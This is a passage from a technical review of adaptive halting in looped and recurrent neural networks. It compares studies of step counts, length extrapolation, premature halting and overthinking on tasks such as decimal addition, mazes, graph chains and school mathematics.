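These results are again from within the training range, and the design rules out testing longer numbers because the input block has no place for a sixth digit. Fojo and colleagues also found that the number of steps didn't need to grow with the number of digits. Their fixed-step network solved the task with three steps on every number, including those with five digits, while their successful ACT networks averaged 5.08 and 6.74 steps. Graves's networks learned a method that takes one step per digit, but a shorter method exists for numbers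 of this size.

In Fojo and colleagues' experiment, ACT failed at two of the four penalties they tried, 0.1 and 0.001, both of which worked for Graves. Length of training may explain the difference. Graves trained his networks for about 16 million weight updates, while the slowest successful network in the later experiment took just under one million.

### Addition beyond the training range

Ibrahimli, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *Adaptive Recurrence as Algorithmic Time for Length Generalization in Addition*, measured accuracy and step counts on numbers longer than any in training. They trained small looped transformers with PonderNet halting. The repeated block was a single transformer layer with two attention heads and a state of 128 values for each token. The network wrote its answer one digit at a time. Each digit had its own halting distribution, so the network could run for a different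 number of steps on each.

Ibrahimli and colleagues wrote all the numbers backwards, with the units first, so that 23 + 18 = 41 became 32+81=14. Carries then move in the same direction as the writing, which makes the task easier than ordinary addition, as they acknowledge. But they left out help that many addition systems get. The network had no positional encodings, the labels that normally give a transformer each token's position, and no marks to show which digits of the two numbers belong together. Its training examples showed the finished answers but not the carries.

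They used three training ranges:

| Digits in training | Mean of the prior before cut-off | Step limit in training | Step limit in testing | Longest numbers with over 99% of sums right | Accuracy at that length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 2 steps | 50 | 60 | 13 digits | 100.0% |
| 1 to 20 | 4 steps | 40 | 120 | 34 digits | 99.7% |
| 1 to 40 | 8 steps | 55 | 200 | 72 digits | 99.5% |

Accuracy here means that every digit of the answer was right, whether or not the network marked its end correctly. The figure for 34 digits averages over all pairs in which the longer number has 34 digits, so it includes sums of a 34-digit number and a much shorter one. Only one of the 67 combinations of lengths has 34 digits in both numbers.

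The networks went 1.3, 1.7 and 1.8 times beyond their training lengths. The three set-ups also had different priors, step limits and amounts of training, so these figures don't show that longer training examples make extrapolation easier. The gains are modest compared with those of systems given more help. Ibrahimli and colleagues cite one that trained on numbers of up to 30 digits and added 200-digit numbers with over 95% accuracy, because digits of the same place value shared a position label. They trained three networks for each range, but only the learning curves cover all three, while the results in the table and the step counts come from one network per range.

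The addition step counts provide evidence that PonderNet's parity test did not. Within a single network, the chosen step grew roughly linearly with the length of the answer, including beyond the training range. For the network trained on 20 digits, the plotted averages rise to about 60 steps, although training capped every run at 40. For the network trained on 40 digits, they rise to well over 100, compared with a training limit of 55. The highest averages come from the longest sums, well past the length at which accuracy began to fall.

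For each sum, Ibrahimli and colleagues report the largest step chosen for any digit of the answer, which exaggerates the growth. A 40-digit answer has more chances of an unusually late stop than a 10-digit one, so this maximum would tend to rise even if a digit's position had no effect on its step count. Ruling that out requires looking at the digits separately.

### The order in which digits become ready

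Ibrahimli and colleagues examined the state from which the network predicts each digit, after every step. They asked at which step the right digit became readable, and whether that step was later for later digits. Four measurements agreed on the answer in the network trained on up to 20 digits:

- They applied the network's own output layer to the state after each step. The right digit had a low probability at first, then a sharply higher one, and the rise came later for digits further along the answer.
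- They trained a simple linear classifier for each step to recover the digit's position in the answer. It succeeded only around the step at which that digit was being worked out.
- The state changed most from one step to the next at around the same time.
- The halting probability rose after the right digit had become readable.

Plotted by digit position and step, these events form a diagonal band, which the paper calls a computation frontier. The band continues past the longest answers in training. A network that improved all the digits together would not produce this diagonal. Step counts are therefore larger on longer sums because the network reaches later digits at later steps, not merely because the maximum is taken over more digits.

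The network probably needs 30 steps for the thirtieth digit because it has to locate that digit in each number, and without position labels it has to count its way there by some means. It should not need 30 steps to pass the carry along digit by digit, as in school addition, because it has already written the previous digit and can work out the carry from that digit and the two input digits above it. If the two input digits add up to 8 or less, there is no carry. If they add up to 10 or more, there is one, and if they add up to 9, there is a carry exactly when the written digit is 0. The accuracy figures fit this explanation, because sums with long chains of carries were about as accurate as others until the networks neared their limit.

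It is also unclear whether the halting unit detects that the digit is ready or tracks the digit's position and stops after a matching number of steps. Either rule would produce a diagonal, because position and readiness rise together. Telling the two rules apart would require sums in which digits at the same position become ready at different times. All the evidence about the frontier is observational, as Ibrahimli and colleagues say. They did not alter the state at the frontier to see whether the answer or the stopping step would change.

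### How low the halting probability has to stay

At test time, the network stopped working on a digit once its cumulative halting probability reached 0.2. As the threshold calculation in the previous section showed, such a low threshold is unforgiving, since a steady halting probability of 0.01 ends the run at step 23. To reach step 60, the network must still be below the threshold after step 59, which means that its probability of having continued that far is above 0.8:

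(1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × … × (1 − λ₅₉) > 0.8.

If the 59 halting probabilities are equal, each must be below 1 − 0.8^(1/59), or about 0.0038. If they are unequal, their average must still be below 0.0038, because λ is never larger than −ln(1 − λ) and their sum therefore has to stay below −ln 0.8, which is 0.223. The corresponding bound is about 0.012 for reaching step 20 and 0.002 for reaching step 120.

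The prior used for the 20-digit network has a halting probability of 0.25 at every step, more than 60 times the bound for step 60. A network that followed the prior would cross the threshold at step 1. The training loss explains why it doesn't. Suppose that the losses ℓₙ at the different steps are fixed and that the halting unit can produce any distribution. The distribution that minimizes PonderNet's loss is then

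pₙ ∝ qₙ × exp(−ℓₙ / β),

where qₙ is the prior's probability for step n and β is the weight of the prior. A network that has to guess a decimal digit has a loss of ln 10, about 2.3. With β = 0.01, as in these experiments, each step before the digit is ready has its probability multiplied by exp(−230), which is about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Stopping early is so costly compared with departing from the prior that training should push the halting probability during the wait almost to zero.

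Once the digit is ready, the losses at further steps are nearly equal, so the best halting probability per step is the prior's. For the 20-digit network this is 0.25, so the cumulative halting probability crosses the threshold of 0.2 at the first step where the digit is ready. For the 40-digit network it is 0.125, and the crossing comes one step later. This matches the observation that halting follows soon after the digit becomes readable. The threshold of 0.2 suits these networks because their priors are high enough to cross it quickly, and it may not suit others. With a prior of 0.01 per step, the same threshold would keep a network running for more than 20 steps after it had the answer.

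The calculation applies only to lengths that occur in training. Nothing in the loss keeps the halting probability low at step 50 of a 40-digit sum. In the experiments, it still stayed low enough for runs to average about 60 steps, which suggests that the stop signal was working. The runs would have ended early if the halting unit had become more active on unfamiliar states, and would have continued to the test limit of 120 steps if it had stopped responding.

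### The fixed 40-step comparison

To test whether halting contributed to the extrapolation, Ibrahimli and colleagues trained one network without it, using the same training data of up to 20 digits. This network took 40 steps on every digit, in training and testing, and learned only from its prediction at the last step. It learned the training lengths well, but on sums of 21 to 30 digits it was far less accurate than the three PonderNet networks.

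The result suggests that halting helped the network solve the longer sums. It does not conflict with Fojo and colleagues' success with fixed step counts, because they tested only difficulty levels seen in training. The fixed 40-step network also did well at those levels. But the result comes from a single run, and a looped network's accuracy on longer inputs can vary greatly between runs. Ibrahimli and colleagues say that more runs would strengthen the comparison.

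Two explanations would remain even if further runs gave the same result. The PonderNet networks may have done better because they could stop each digit at a suitable step, or because PonderNet's loss scores predictions at many different steps during training. Such training could produce a more reusable computation regardless of how the network halts at test time. This second explanation should be taken seriously because Kuo and colleagues found that randomly varying the number of training steps made looped networks more consistent on longer binary additions. The fixed network also had to preserve each early digit's answer until step 40, which made its task harder in one respect. Running the trained PonderNet networks for a fixed 40 steps, with their halting units switched off, would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

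### Failure with steps to spare

The network trained on 20 digits gradually lost accuracy beyond 34 digits, although the average step at which it chose to halt stayed well below the test limit of 120. The other two networks also lost accuracy while their average step counts were below the limit. Raising the limit further would therefore not have fixed most of the errors.

Ibrahimli and colleagues suggest several causes: the finite step limits, the prior's bias toward short runs, and drift in the frontier or in the layer that reads out the digits. The test limits are probably not the cause, for the reason just given, but the training limits could still matter. The 20-digit network never ran past step 40 in training, so training didn't correct any small errors that build up in its state after that point. The prior has no direct effect at test time, but it influenced what the halting unit learned.

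Drift could cause two failures. The halting unit might stop a digit before the frontier reaches it, and a few more steps would then give the right answer. Or the frontier might blur, so that the right digit isn't readable at any step. Both would appear as a wrong digit and a chosen step well below the limit. To tell them apart, one would have to let the network continue on the sums it got wrong and compare its best-step accuracy with its chosen-step accuracy.

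## Why more steps do not always bring a right answer

The decimal-addition networks kept taking more steps on longer numbers after their accuracy began to fall. Two other studies report both step counts and accuracy on harder inputs for at least some of their tasks. Veerabadran, Ravishankar and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive recurrent vision performs zero-shot computation scaling to unseen difficulty levels*, added ACT halting units to image-processing networks and tested them on longer curves and larger mazes than in training. Moosa, Lohit and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers*, built ANIRA, a looped transformer that learns a separate step count for each token, and tested it on algorithm problems of unseen sizes and on school mathematics.

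### Four possible outcomes

On inputs beyond the training range, a network's average step count can rise or stay flat, and its accuracy can hold or fall.

| Outcome | What it permits one to infer | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Steps rise, accuracy holds | The halting unit let the network run longer, and the answers stayed right. The extra steps may not have been necessary. | Sequences of 512 swaps; decimal addition up to 1.8 times the training length; the best PathFinder network of Veerabadran and colleagues |
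| Steps rise, accuracy falls | The stopping signal changed with the input. The steps may have been too few, too many or no longer useful. | Decimal addition at greater lengths; the largest mazes of Veerabadran and colleagues; the algorithm problems of Moosa and colleagues |
| Steps flat, accuracy holds | The harder inputs needed no more steps than the network already took. | Possibly PonderNet's parity test |
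| Steps flat, accuracy falls | The average step count did not respond to difficulty. A longer run may or may not have helped. | The school mathematics questions of Moosa and colleagues |

PonderNet's parity test could belong in the first or third row, because its step count on easier vectors is missing. The school mathematics questions come in three levels of difficulty, but the model had trained on a large mathematics corpus with no clear upper limit on difficulty, so the harder questions are not strictly beyond its training range.

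A network can take more steps on harder inputs and still stop too early. If its average rises from four steps to five, it shows step extrapolation, but five is too few when the harder inputs need eight. To find out whether the extra steps mattered, an experimenter can cut the runs back to the number of steps taken on training inputs. To test whether the network stopped too early, the experimenter can let it continue past its chosen step, as the next section describes.

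### Longer curves and larger mazes

A PathFinder image contains two long dashed curves, some shorter distractors and two disks. The network must decide whether the disks mark the two ends of the same curve. Veerabadran and colleagues trained the network on a mixture of curves with 9, 14 and 18 segments and tested it on curves with 21 and 24. In their maze task, the network marks the route from start to finish, and an answer counts as correct only if every pixel is right. They trained on 9 × 9 and 15 × 15 mazes and tested on 19 × 19 and 25 × 25 mazes.

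Two networks with ACT learned both tasks: ConvGRU, an established design with gates that control how much of the state each step overwrites, and LocRNN, a new design based on a model of the visual cortex. In both, the area of the image that can influence a given point grows linearly with the number of steps, so a longer curve should need more steps. Pictures of LocRNN's state suggest that it traces a curve from both ends and answers according to whether the traces meet.

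The table gives the percentage of right answers. Guessing would score 50% on PathFinder and 0% on mazes.

| Network and stopping rule | PathFinder, 9–18 segments (training range) | 21 segments | 24 segments | Mazes, 9 × 9 and 15 × 15 (training range) | 19 × 19 | 25 × 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LocRNN, ACT | 97.1 | 92.9 | 85.8 | 98.4 | 86.8 | 50.0 |
| ConvGRU, ACT | 95.3 | 82.6 | 74.1 | 98.4 | 75.1 | 46.9 |
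| hConvGRU, as many steps as in training | 89.7 | 64.2 | 58.4 | 99.7 | 16.2 | 5.3 |
| hConvGRU, stops when its state settles | 89.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 99.5 | 50.3 | 21.4 |
| R-ResNet-30, ACT | 49.4 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On curves of 9 segments, the ACT networks typically stopped after 4 to 6 steps. On curves of 21 and 24 segments, LocRNN took 9 steps on most images and ConvGRU took up to 7. On mazes, step count correlated strongly and positively with route length in both networks, and the networks took more steps on the longer test mazes than on the shorter training mazes.

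The PathFinder figures support a weaker claim than Veerabadran and colleagues' conclusion that the networks solved harder problems by running for more steps than they ever had in training. A run of 9 steps was longer than the runs on easy curves but within the 12 steps that training allowed. LocRNN also took the same typical number of steps on curves of 21 and 24 segments, although its accuracy was 7 points lower on the longer curves. One or two more steps might have corrected some of the wrong answers, or the tracing itself might have failed.

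The largest mazes show more clearly that extra steps do not guarantee a right answer, since both ACT networks took more steps on longer routes but solved only about half of these mazes. Part of the drop in accuracy may come from the scoring, because a longer route has more pixels that can be wrong and a single error makes the whole answer count as wrong.

The two rows for hConvGRU, a gated network without ACT, show nearly identical accuracy within the training range and apparently describe the same trained networks. With the step count fixed at its training value, they solved 16.2% of the 19 × 19 mazes. When each run continued until the state had almost stopped changing, they solved 50.3%. Keeping the step count fixed therefore caused some of the failures on mazes, because a different stopping rule produced many more right answers without retraining. On PathFinder, the same rule reduced accuracy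 to chance. Only one of three hConvGRU training runs had learned PathFinder, so that comparison depends on one network.

R-ResNet-30, a looped network without gates, failed with ACT even at the training difficulties, so its failure on harder inputs is not evidence about extrapolation. A variant of hConvGRU designed to have stable states stayed at chance on PathFinder. On mazes, it solved 78.3% at the training size but only 2.9% at 19 × 19. The published accuracy tables include no LocRNN or ConvGRU without ACT, so they don't show how much of the success came from learned halting and how much from the design of the repeated block.

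### Deciding the depth early or step by step

ANIRA surrounds its repeated block with ordinary layers, one set before the loop and one after it. Moosa and colleagues built two versions that differ in when they decide how many steps a token gets:

- The early version, ANIRA-E, reads each token's state before the first step and outputs a probability for every depth from 1 to the limit. At test time it takes the most likely depth.
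- The stepwise version, ANIRA-O, outputs a halting probability after each step, as PonderNet does, and stops when the cumulative probability reaches 0.5.

A token that has stopped keeps its state, and the tokens that continue can still read it. Both versions learn from the same loss:

L = prediction loss + γ · KL(q ‖ p), with p(d) ∝ b⁻ᵈ.

Here q is the network's distribution over depths, p is the prior, and γ sets the prior's weight. For the algorithm problems, the limit was 6 steps and b was 2, so the prior made each depth half as probable as the one before, with a mean of about 1.9 steps. Training draws one depth for each token and scores the resulting prediction. ANIRA is therefore trained on the kind of state it uses at test time, unlike the models Wu and colleagues examined.

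The stepwise version can in principle copy any decision of the early one by ignoring everything that happens during the loop, but the early version cannot copy every stepwise decision, because some information exists only after several steps of computation. Moosa and colleagues looked for this difference in BREVO, a task in which the network lists every node that a given node of a graph depends on. They fitted a regression to predict the number of steps on each answer token, holding graph size constant.

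In the early version, the step count depended mostly on a node's number of outgoing links, a fixed property of the graph. In the stepwise version, it also depended on how far a search through the graph had progressed, with a coefficient for search depth of 0.302, compared with −0.005 in the early version. These are only correlations, measured on graphs within the training range, but they suggest that a stepwise halting unit can respond to the progress of a computation as well as to how hard the input looks.

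Within the training range, both versions took more steps on harder inputs without difficulty labels. They averaged 94.3% accuracy on MANO arithmetic expressions with 3 to 16 operations and 100% on BREVO graphs with 3 to 30 nodes. During training, their step counts first climbed, often close to the limit, and then fell while accuracy stayed high. This drop leaves fewer spare steps for harder inputs.

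### Unseen input sizes

CLRS-Text is a collection of classical algorithm problems written as text, such as sorting a list, finding a pattern in a string or computing shortest paths, and it normally includes a worked trace of each algorithm. Moosa and colleagues removed the traces, which left 23 distinct tasks with only questions and answers, and trained each version of ANIRA on all of them together. One task has inputs of constant size, so it cannot show how the number of steps changes with input size. For the others, the training examples cover only some sizes, with gaps between them.

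The average depth rose with input size, though often only slightly. In the published plots, it rises from roughly 2.4 to 3 steps on sorting and from roughly 2 to 5 on string matching. Accuracy dropped sharply at sizes absent from training, including sizes between the training sizes. This happened in both versions of ANIRA and across the tasks.

Suppose that a network solves lists of 16 and 20 items but fails on lists of 18. A list of 18 should need no more steps than a list of 20, so if the network's step count at 18 lies between the other two, a shortage of steps probably did not cause the failure. Moosa and colleagues infer from failures at such in-between sizes that the networks learned separate solutions for particular sizes instead of one algorithm for all of them. The halting unit in such a network can track size, which is easy to detect, even when the computation it controls does not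 work at that size.

A shortage of steps is harder to rule out at sizes above the training range. The plotted averages stay below the limit of 6, but a few answer tokens could still have reached it. The averages also exclude computation on the question. On MANO, the early version began working out the expression while reading it, and it used the most steps on an operator that came after a large completed part of the expression. A network could therefore do more work on a longer problem without using more steps on the answer.

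Moosa and colleagues also tested the two versions of ANIRA, a looped network of fixed depth and an ordinary transformer on MANO expressions with up to 30 operations, which is beyond the training range. All four were nearly perfect up to 16 operations, but their accuracy fell sharply after that. The stepwise version declined more slowly than the early version and the fixed-depth network. It was also more accurate than both on the longest expressions, though its accuracy was still low.

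This test cannot be placed in the four-outcome table because the paper gives no step counts for the longer expressions. The limit was 14 steps, and the early version already averaged close to that on the longest training expressions. It had little room to take more steps on harder ones, so its failure is weak evidence about what a halting unit would do without such a limit.

### Harder questions at the same depth

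For a test in ordinary language, Moosa and colleagues added both kinds of decision to a looped Llama model and trained it further on about 5 billion tokens of mathematical text. GSM-Symbolic is a set of school mathematics questions generated from templates. Its P1 questions have one more clause than those in the main set, and its P2 questions have two more. The baseline model always takes 8 steps.

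| Questions | Baseline, 8 steps: accuracy (%) | Early version: accuracy (%) | Early version: average steps | Stepwise version: accuracy (%) | Stepwise version: average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 46.26 | 45.70 | 6.06 | 43.68 | 4.11 |
| P1, one extra clause | 23.54 | 24.06 | 6.00 | 23.02 | 4.11 |
| P2, two extra clauses | 5.80 | 5.80 | 5.98 | 5.08 | 4.00 |

The stepwise version's accuracy fell from 43.7% to 5.1% while its step count stayed at about 4. Most of the decline would probably have occurred even if the halting unit had recognized the harder questions and used all 8 steps. The baseline took 8 steps on every question, and its accuracy on the P2 questions was only 0.7 percentage points higher.

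The comparison doesn't show that depth is irrelevant to these questions. The baseline also has a flat step count, and the experiment did not test whether 16 or 32 steps would have helped. The baseline is a separate model, so its results don't show what the stepwise version would have answered if it had continued. The step counts are also averages per answer token. If the model writes longer solutions to harder questions, it does more total computation at the same average depth.

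### How a looped transformer continues past its training length

An experimenter can study the computation separately from the stopping rule by setting the number of steps directly. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, did this with two kinds of looped transformer and examined their internal states. In their main task, the network receives a starting entity and a list of relations, and has to follow those relations through a knowledge graph to find the last entity in the chain. The networks were trained on chains of up to 11 relations, with the right answer given only for the last entity.

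The two networks differ in several ways, including how the number of steps was set during training. The matched network takes as many steps as the input has tokens and receives the input again at every step. The decoupled network receives the input once, and during training its number of steps is drawn from between 2 and 8, regardless of the chain's length.

The matched network keeps the current entity at one fixed position, where it will give the answer. At each step, its attention moves to the next relation, and the network applies that relation to the entity. To test this account, Liang and colleagues replaced the stored entity with one from a different example. At the 14th relation, three past the training range, the network applied its own next relation to the replacement entity in 95.2% of cases.

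The network also has to keep track of which relations it has already used. A relation's internal state changes after use, and this change marks it as used. When the experimenters gave the 14th relation its after-use state too early, the network usually skipped it, and accuracy at that point fell to 9.4%. Adding one fixed vector, computed from relations 5 to 11, restored accuracy to 93.8%. The network could continue past 11 relations because both the marker and the rule for applying a relation still worked at later positions.

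In the decoupled network, each intermediate entity appears at the position of the relation that leads to it. The front of finished entities advances by one or two positions per step, much like the frontier in decimal addition. An entity behind the front soon becomes unusable. Five steps after the second entity of a chain appeared, the network's output layer still decoded it correctly in 96.9% of examples. But when the experimenters placed this older state at the front, the average probability of the right next entity peaked at 0.038, compared with 0.650 for a fresh state.

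A state can contain the right value and still be useless for further computation. A halting unit that detected only the value would not detect whether the state was usable. Extra steps can also make earlier results worse. On chains of 29 relations, the average probability of the right entity at the first 11 positions fell from 0.769 after 11 steps to 0.540 after 30.

### What breaks on very long inputs

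Both networks failed on chains of 29 relations, although the matched network ran for as many steps as its training scheme required. Liang and colleagues used the correct answers to find the best number of steps for the decoupled network at each chain length.

| Relations | Matched network: accuracy (%) | Matched network: steps | Decoupled network: accuracy (%) | Decoupled network: best number of steps |
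|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 100 | 12 | 96.9 | 9 |
| 19 | 70.3 | 20 | 40.6 | 15 |
| 29 | 1.6 | 30 | 3.1 | 14 |

The experimenters chose one number of steps for all chains of a given length, so a rule that chose a number for each chain might do somewhat better. Running longer did not help. On chains of 19 relations, the decoupled network's accuracy fell from 40.6% after 15 steps to 23.4% after 30.

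In the matched network, much of the error comes from the length of the input. Liang and colleagues compared chains of 29 relations with shorter chains made of their first 19. Relations 12 to 19 require the same steps in both runs, yet the network found the right next entity in 84.0% of cases in the short run and 5.5% in the long one. When they copied the state at the answer position from the short run into the long one, just before the step being tested, accuracy rose to 83.6%. The network could still use the relations in the long input, but the additional ones had corrupted the state that held the current entity.

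A separate set of runs on chains of 29 relations supports the same conclusion. The first error came at about the eighth relation on average, although the network had learned to follow 11. Most of the errors began before the runs had passed the number of steps used in training, so the extra steps did not cause them.

After an error, the network almost never recovered. Of 64 chains with 19 relations, 21 contained an error before the last stage, and only one of those still ended with the right answer. With 29 relations, all 64 chains contained an error. A correct entity appeared again later in 22 of them, but the network never stayed correct from there to the end. The matched network overwrites its only copy of the current entity at each step, so after a mistake it has no earlier value to return to.

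If errors are permanent, the probability of a fully correct run is the product of the probabilities of getting through each relation. With a constant error rate h per relation, it is

S = (1 − h)ᴷ

for a chain of K relations. An accuracy of 70.3% on 19 relations would correspond to an error rate of about 1.8% per relation. At that rate, accuracy on 29 relations would be 58%, far above the measured 1.6%. The error rate must therefore rise with the length of the chain.

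A small, constant chance of halting at each waiting step produces the same kind of curve, so a graph of accuracy against input length cannot show whether a network stops too early or makes mistakes it cannot repair.

### Right answers without the expected steps

A right answer on a longer input doesn't show that the network carried out each step of the intended procedure. Liang and colleagues tested this with chains of modular arithmetic, in which each step multiplies the current value by a given number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by a modulus. The matched network extrapolated to longer chains for all five composite moduli but for only one of three prime moduli. With a modulus of 50, it gave right final answers on longer chains even though the experimenters could barely read the early intermediate values from its state.

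Composite moduli allow shortcuts. With M = 50, multiplying by 10 and then adding 1, done twice, gives 11 whatever the starting value. A network could ignore everything before those two steps and still be right. Less extreme multipliers erase part of the earlier value, so a network often needs only partial information about the start of a chain. With a prime modulus and nonzero multipliers, different values always stay different, so a network cannot safely ignore anything. The same holds for the knowledge-graph task, where the matched network's intermediate entities were almost perfectly readable.

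The evidence that intermediate values are missing is limited, because Liang and colleagues read the states through the network's own output layer and could have missed values stored in another form. The modular arithmetic still shows that if the start of a chain has no effect on the answer, a network could stay accurate on longer chains without needing more steps.

A convincing test of step extrapolation needs a task in which every part of the input affects the answer. The sequences of 512 swaps meet this condition, because each swap is reversible and leaving one out changes the final order. Skipping the early swaps therefore cannot explain the networks' accuracy on that task.

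## Premature halting and how to recognise it

A network that chooses its own number of steps can answer wrongly because it stopped too early, because it stopped too late, or because it would not have produced the right answer at any step. The decimal-addition networks' errors on long numbers, for example, could have had any of these causes. An experimenter can't tell which from the chosen step alone, and also needs the answers the network would have given at other steps.

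### The forced-continuation test

The experimenter takes an input that the network got wrong, switches off the stopping rule, and reruns the network on it with the same weights, continuing past the step where it originally halted to a limit fixed in advance. The experimenter checks the answer after every step, including those before the original halt.

| Where the right answer appears | Diagnosis |
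|---|---|
| After the chosen step, and it lasts | The network stopped too early (premature halting) |
| Before the chosen step, but the network then loses it | The network stopped too late (overthinking) |
| At no step | The computation failed within the steps tested |
| After the chosen step, but only briefly | Undecided: a lucky guess, or an answer the network cannot keep |

An input can meet the first two conditions at once. For example, if a network is right at step 3, stops with a wrong answer at step 5, and would have been right again from step 8 onwards, then either stopping at step 3 or continuing to step 8 would have given the right answer.

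*AdaLoop* (2026) describes a vision model trained with three steps. On some problems, such as tracing a path or reading a metro map, its answer became right at step 4 and stayed right through step 6, so three steps were too few. But its average accuracy stayed roughly flat beyond step 3, so other answers must have gone from right to wrong about as often. In an example from *Learning to Reason With Adaptive Computation* (2016), a network with ACT stopped too late. It answered wrongly after several steps but would have been right after one.

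Premature halting is hard to recognise from the stopped run alone. In the looped models tested in *LEV* (2026), confidence barely separated wrong answers that more steps would fix from other wrong answers.

Experimenters can test many stopping rules on the same runs. Pagadala ran Ouro through all four steps on every question, stored the answer at each step, and then worked out which stored answer each rule would have chosen. On 600 questions, runs that actually stopped early gave the same answers as the stored ones.

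This method revealed premature halting on Social IQa, a set of multiple-choice questions not used to set up the rules. The separately trained predictor stopped early on most of these questions, and its accuracy was 3.26 percentage points lower than when all four steps were run. At least 3.26% of the questions were therefore answered correctly at step 4 but not at the step where the predictor stopped. Because the runs ended at step 4, it is unknown whether further steps would have changed those correct answers.

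Pagadala's predictor learned to detect when the answer would not change again, whether or not it was right. Once a network has settled on a wrong answer, running it longer will not correct the answer, so stopping then is not premature.

The third diagnosis depends on how many steps the experimenter lets the network run. Some of the networks described below were trained with 30 steps and solved much larger problems after about 200. An experimenter who stopped at step 40 would have classed those problems as failures of computation.

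### Right answers by chance

The more steps an experimenter checks, the more likely it is that a guess will be right at one of them. With c equally likely answers and k independent guesses, the probability of at least one right guess is

1 − (1 − 1/c)ᵏ.

Five random guesses between two possible answers include the right one 97% of the time. A parity network that guessed at random after each of five steps would therefore seem to find the right answer at some point on nearly every input. With ten possible answers, five guesses include the right one 41% of the time.

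Requiring the answer to stay correct over successive steps helps, since five independent guesses at a yes-or-no question are all right only 3% of the time. But a network's successive answers are not independent. If a network settles on "odd" before processing the whole input, its answer will be right, and stay right, on about half of inputs.

Counting changes in both directions therefore helps. If a network is only guessing, answers should change from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right. If it regularly stops too early, continuing should correct more answers than it spoils. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026) sorts answers into those that stay right, stay wrong, are lost or are recovered. On the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, its model scored 55.05% with one iteration per question and 42.93% with four. The model lost 24 more right answers than it recovered, so a recovery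 on any one question would be weak evidence that one iteration had been too few.

A long answer is much less likely to be right by chance. The sum of two 20-digit binary numbers can have 21 digits, and a random guess gets all 21 right about once in two million attempts.

### Overthinking

Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, studied overthinking in image classifiers with a fixed number of layers. They attached six small classifiers at different depths and compared their predictions with the network's final prediction. For up to about 95% of images, the right prediction was available before the last layer, so the remaining computation was wasted. In up to about 50% of the networks' errors, an earlier prediction had been right. They called this the destructive effect, and it is what overthinking usually means in looped networks.

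Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, found that the looped networks of Schwarzschild and colleagues lost accuracy when run for too many steps. On chess puzzles, accuracy fell sharply after about 70 steps. Bansal and colleagues proposed two remedies.

The first, called recall, gives the block a fresh copy of the input at every step. Without it, the network's only record of the problem is its own state, which can lose or distort information over hundreds of steps. With recall, the network can rebuild whatever its state has lost.

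The second remedy, progressive training, teaches the network to improve a partly finished state. If m is the largest number of training steps, each update works as follows:

1. The network runs for n steps, with n chosen at random between 0 and m − 1. Training does not adjust the weights on the basis of these steps.
2. It continues for another k steps, with k chosen at random between 1 and m − n. The progressive loss scores the answer after these steps.
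3. The network separately runs for all m steps from the beginning, which gives the ordinary loss.

The total loss is

L = (1 − α) · L_full + α · L_progressive,

where α sets the balance between the two. Because the starting point varies, the network cannot rely on knowing how many steps it has already taken. This discourages rules based on counting steps.

Bansal and colleagues trained their networks with at most 30 steps. On prefix sums, networks trained on 32-bit strings with both remedies solved more than 97% of 512-bit strings after about 200 steps, while the earlier design solved none. Networks with recall alone eventually reached the same accuracy but took about twice as many steps. Networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes were tested on 59 × 59 mazes. Those with both remedies solved 97% on average, those with recall alone solved 83%, and those without recall failed.

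They also solved 74 of 100 mazes measuring 201 × 201. Of the 26 failures, 20 had only one wrong pixel. An example maze of this size took 2,000 steps.

The states of the improved networks appeared to converge, changing less and less from one step to the next. When the experimenters erased a network's state after it had solved a maze, it solved the maze again from the input. When they gave it the finished state from a different maze, it still solved the maze in its input.

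Bansal and colleagues concluded that such networks need no learned or hand-written stopping rule, because a user can set a large number of steps without the risk that extra steps will spoil the answer. This removes the danger of stopping too late, but someone still has to choose a number large enough for the hardest input, and easy inputs would then run for just as long.

In preliminary experiments, networks trained with a loss that penalized long running times solved 72.45% of the 512-bit strings. They solved 93.8% of 33 × 33 mazes but none of the 59 × 59 mazes. These networks had no halting unit, so they could not have stopped too early, and the time penalty seems to have damaged the computation itself.

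Overthinking still affects newer models. Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, ran a version of the Tiny Recursive Model for 72 steps on very hard Sudoku puzzles. Its accuracy peaked at 62.2% after 18 steps, then fell to 58.1% by the end. Among puzzles that it and a second model had both solved within 36 steps, it lost 19.7% of its solutions within another 36. Overall accuracy fell much less, presumably because newly solved puzzles offset many of these losses.

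The second model, which learns how much of each update to accept, kept all its solutions over the same period. Unlike recall, this design preserves a weighted summary of earlier states. Baek and colleagues had found that TRM was still improving at 320 steps, so the amount of overthinking can vary between trained versions of the same design.

*Loopback Transformer* (2026) reports that a 191-million-parameter language model with ordinary connections between steps became worse at predicting text when it ran for more steps than it had in training. Its loss rose by 0.454, compared with 0.060 for a model with modified connections.

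### Answers that a network cannot keep

The forced-continuation test assumes that a network that has found the right answer will keep it when run for more steps. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* that whether it does depends on training. Their networks read the rules of a small machine and a sequence of up to 32 inputs, then worked out the machine's state and output after each input. The networks took one step per input, and training scored only the last position, after the last step.

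On sequences of 32 inputs, these networks were always right at step 32. One step later their accuracy was 60.8%, and by step 64 it had fallen to 22.3%. Training on a randomly chosen position instead of the last one raised accuracy at step 64 to 99.8%. The network finishes early positions before the end of the run, so scoring them at the end trains it to keep finished answers.

Varying the number of spare steps during training also helped. Networks trained with a random number of spare steps between zero and eight, averaging four, were right 85.6% of the time at step 64, compared with 30.0% for networks trained with exactly four.

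An adaptation of progressive training worked less well. Only one of three networks learned the task, and it later lost most of its right answers. When Zhou and colleagues kept the same random stopping points but used all the steps to adjust the weights, all three networks learned the task and were 97.9% accurate at step 64. The benefit in this task apparently came from varying the number of steps. This may not hold for other tasks, since removing the random starting point in Bansal and colleagues' prefix-sum experiments lowered accuracy from 97.12% to 90.27%.

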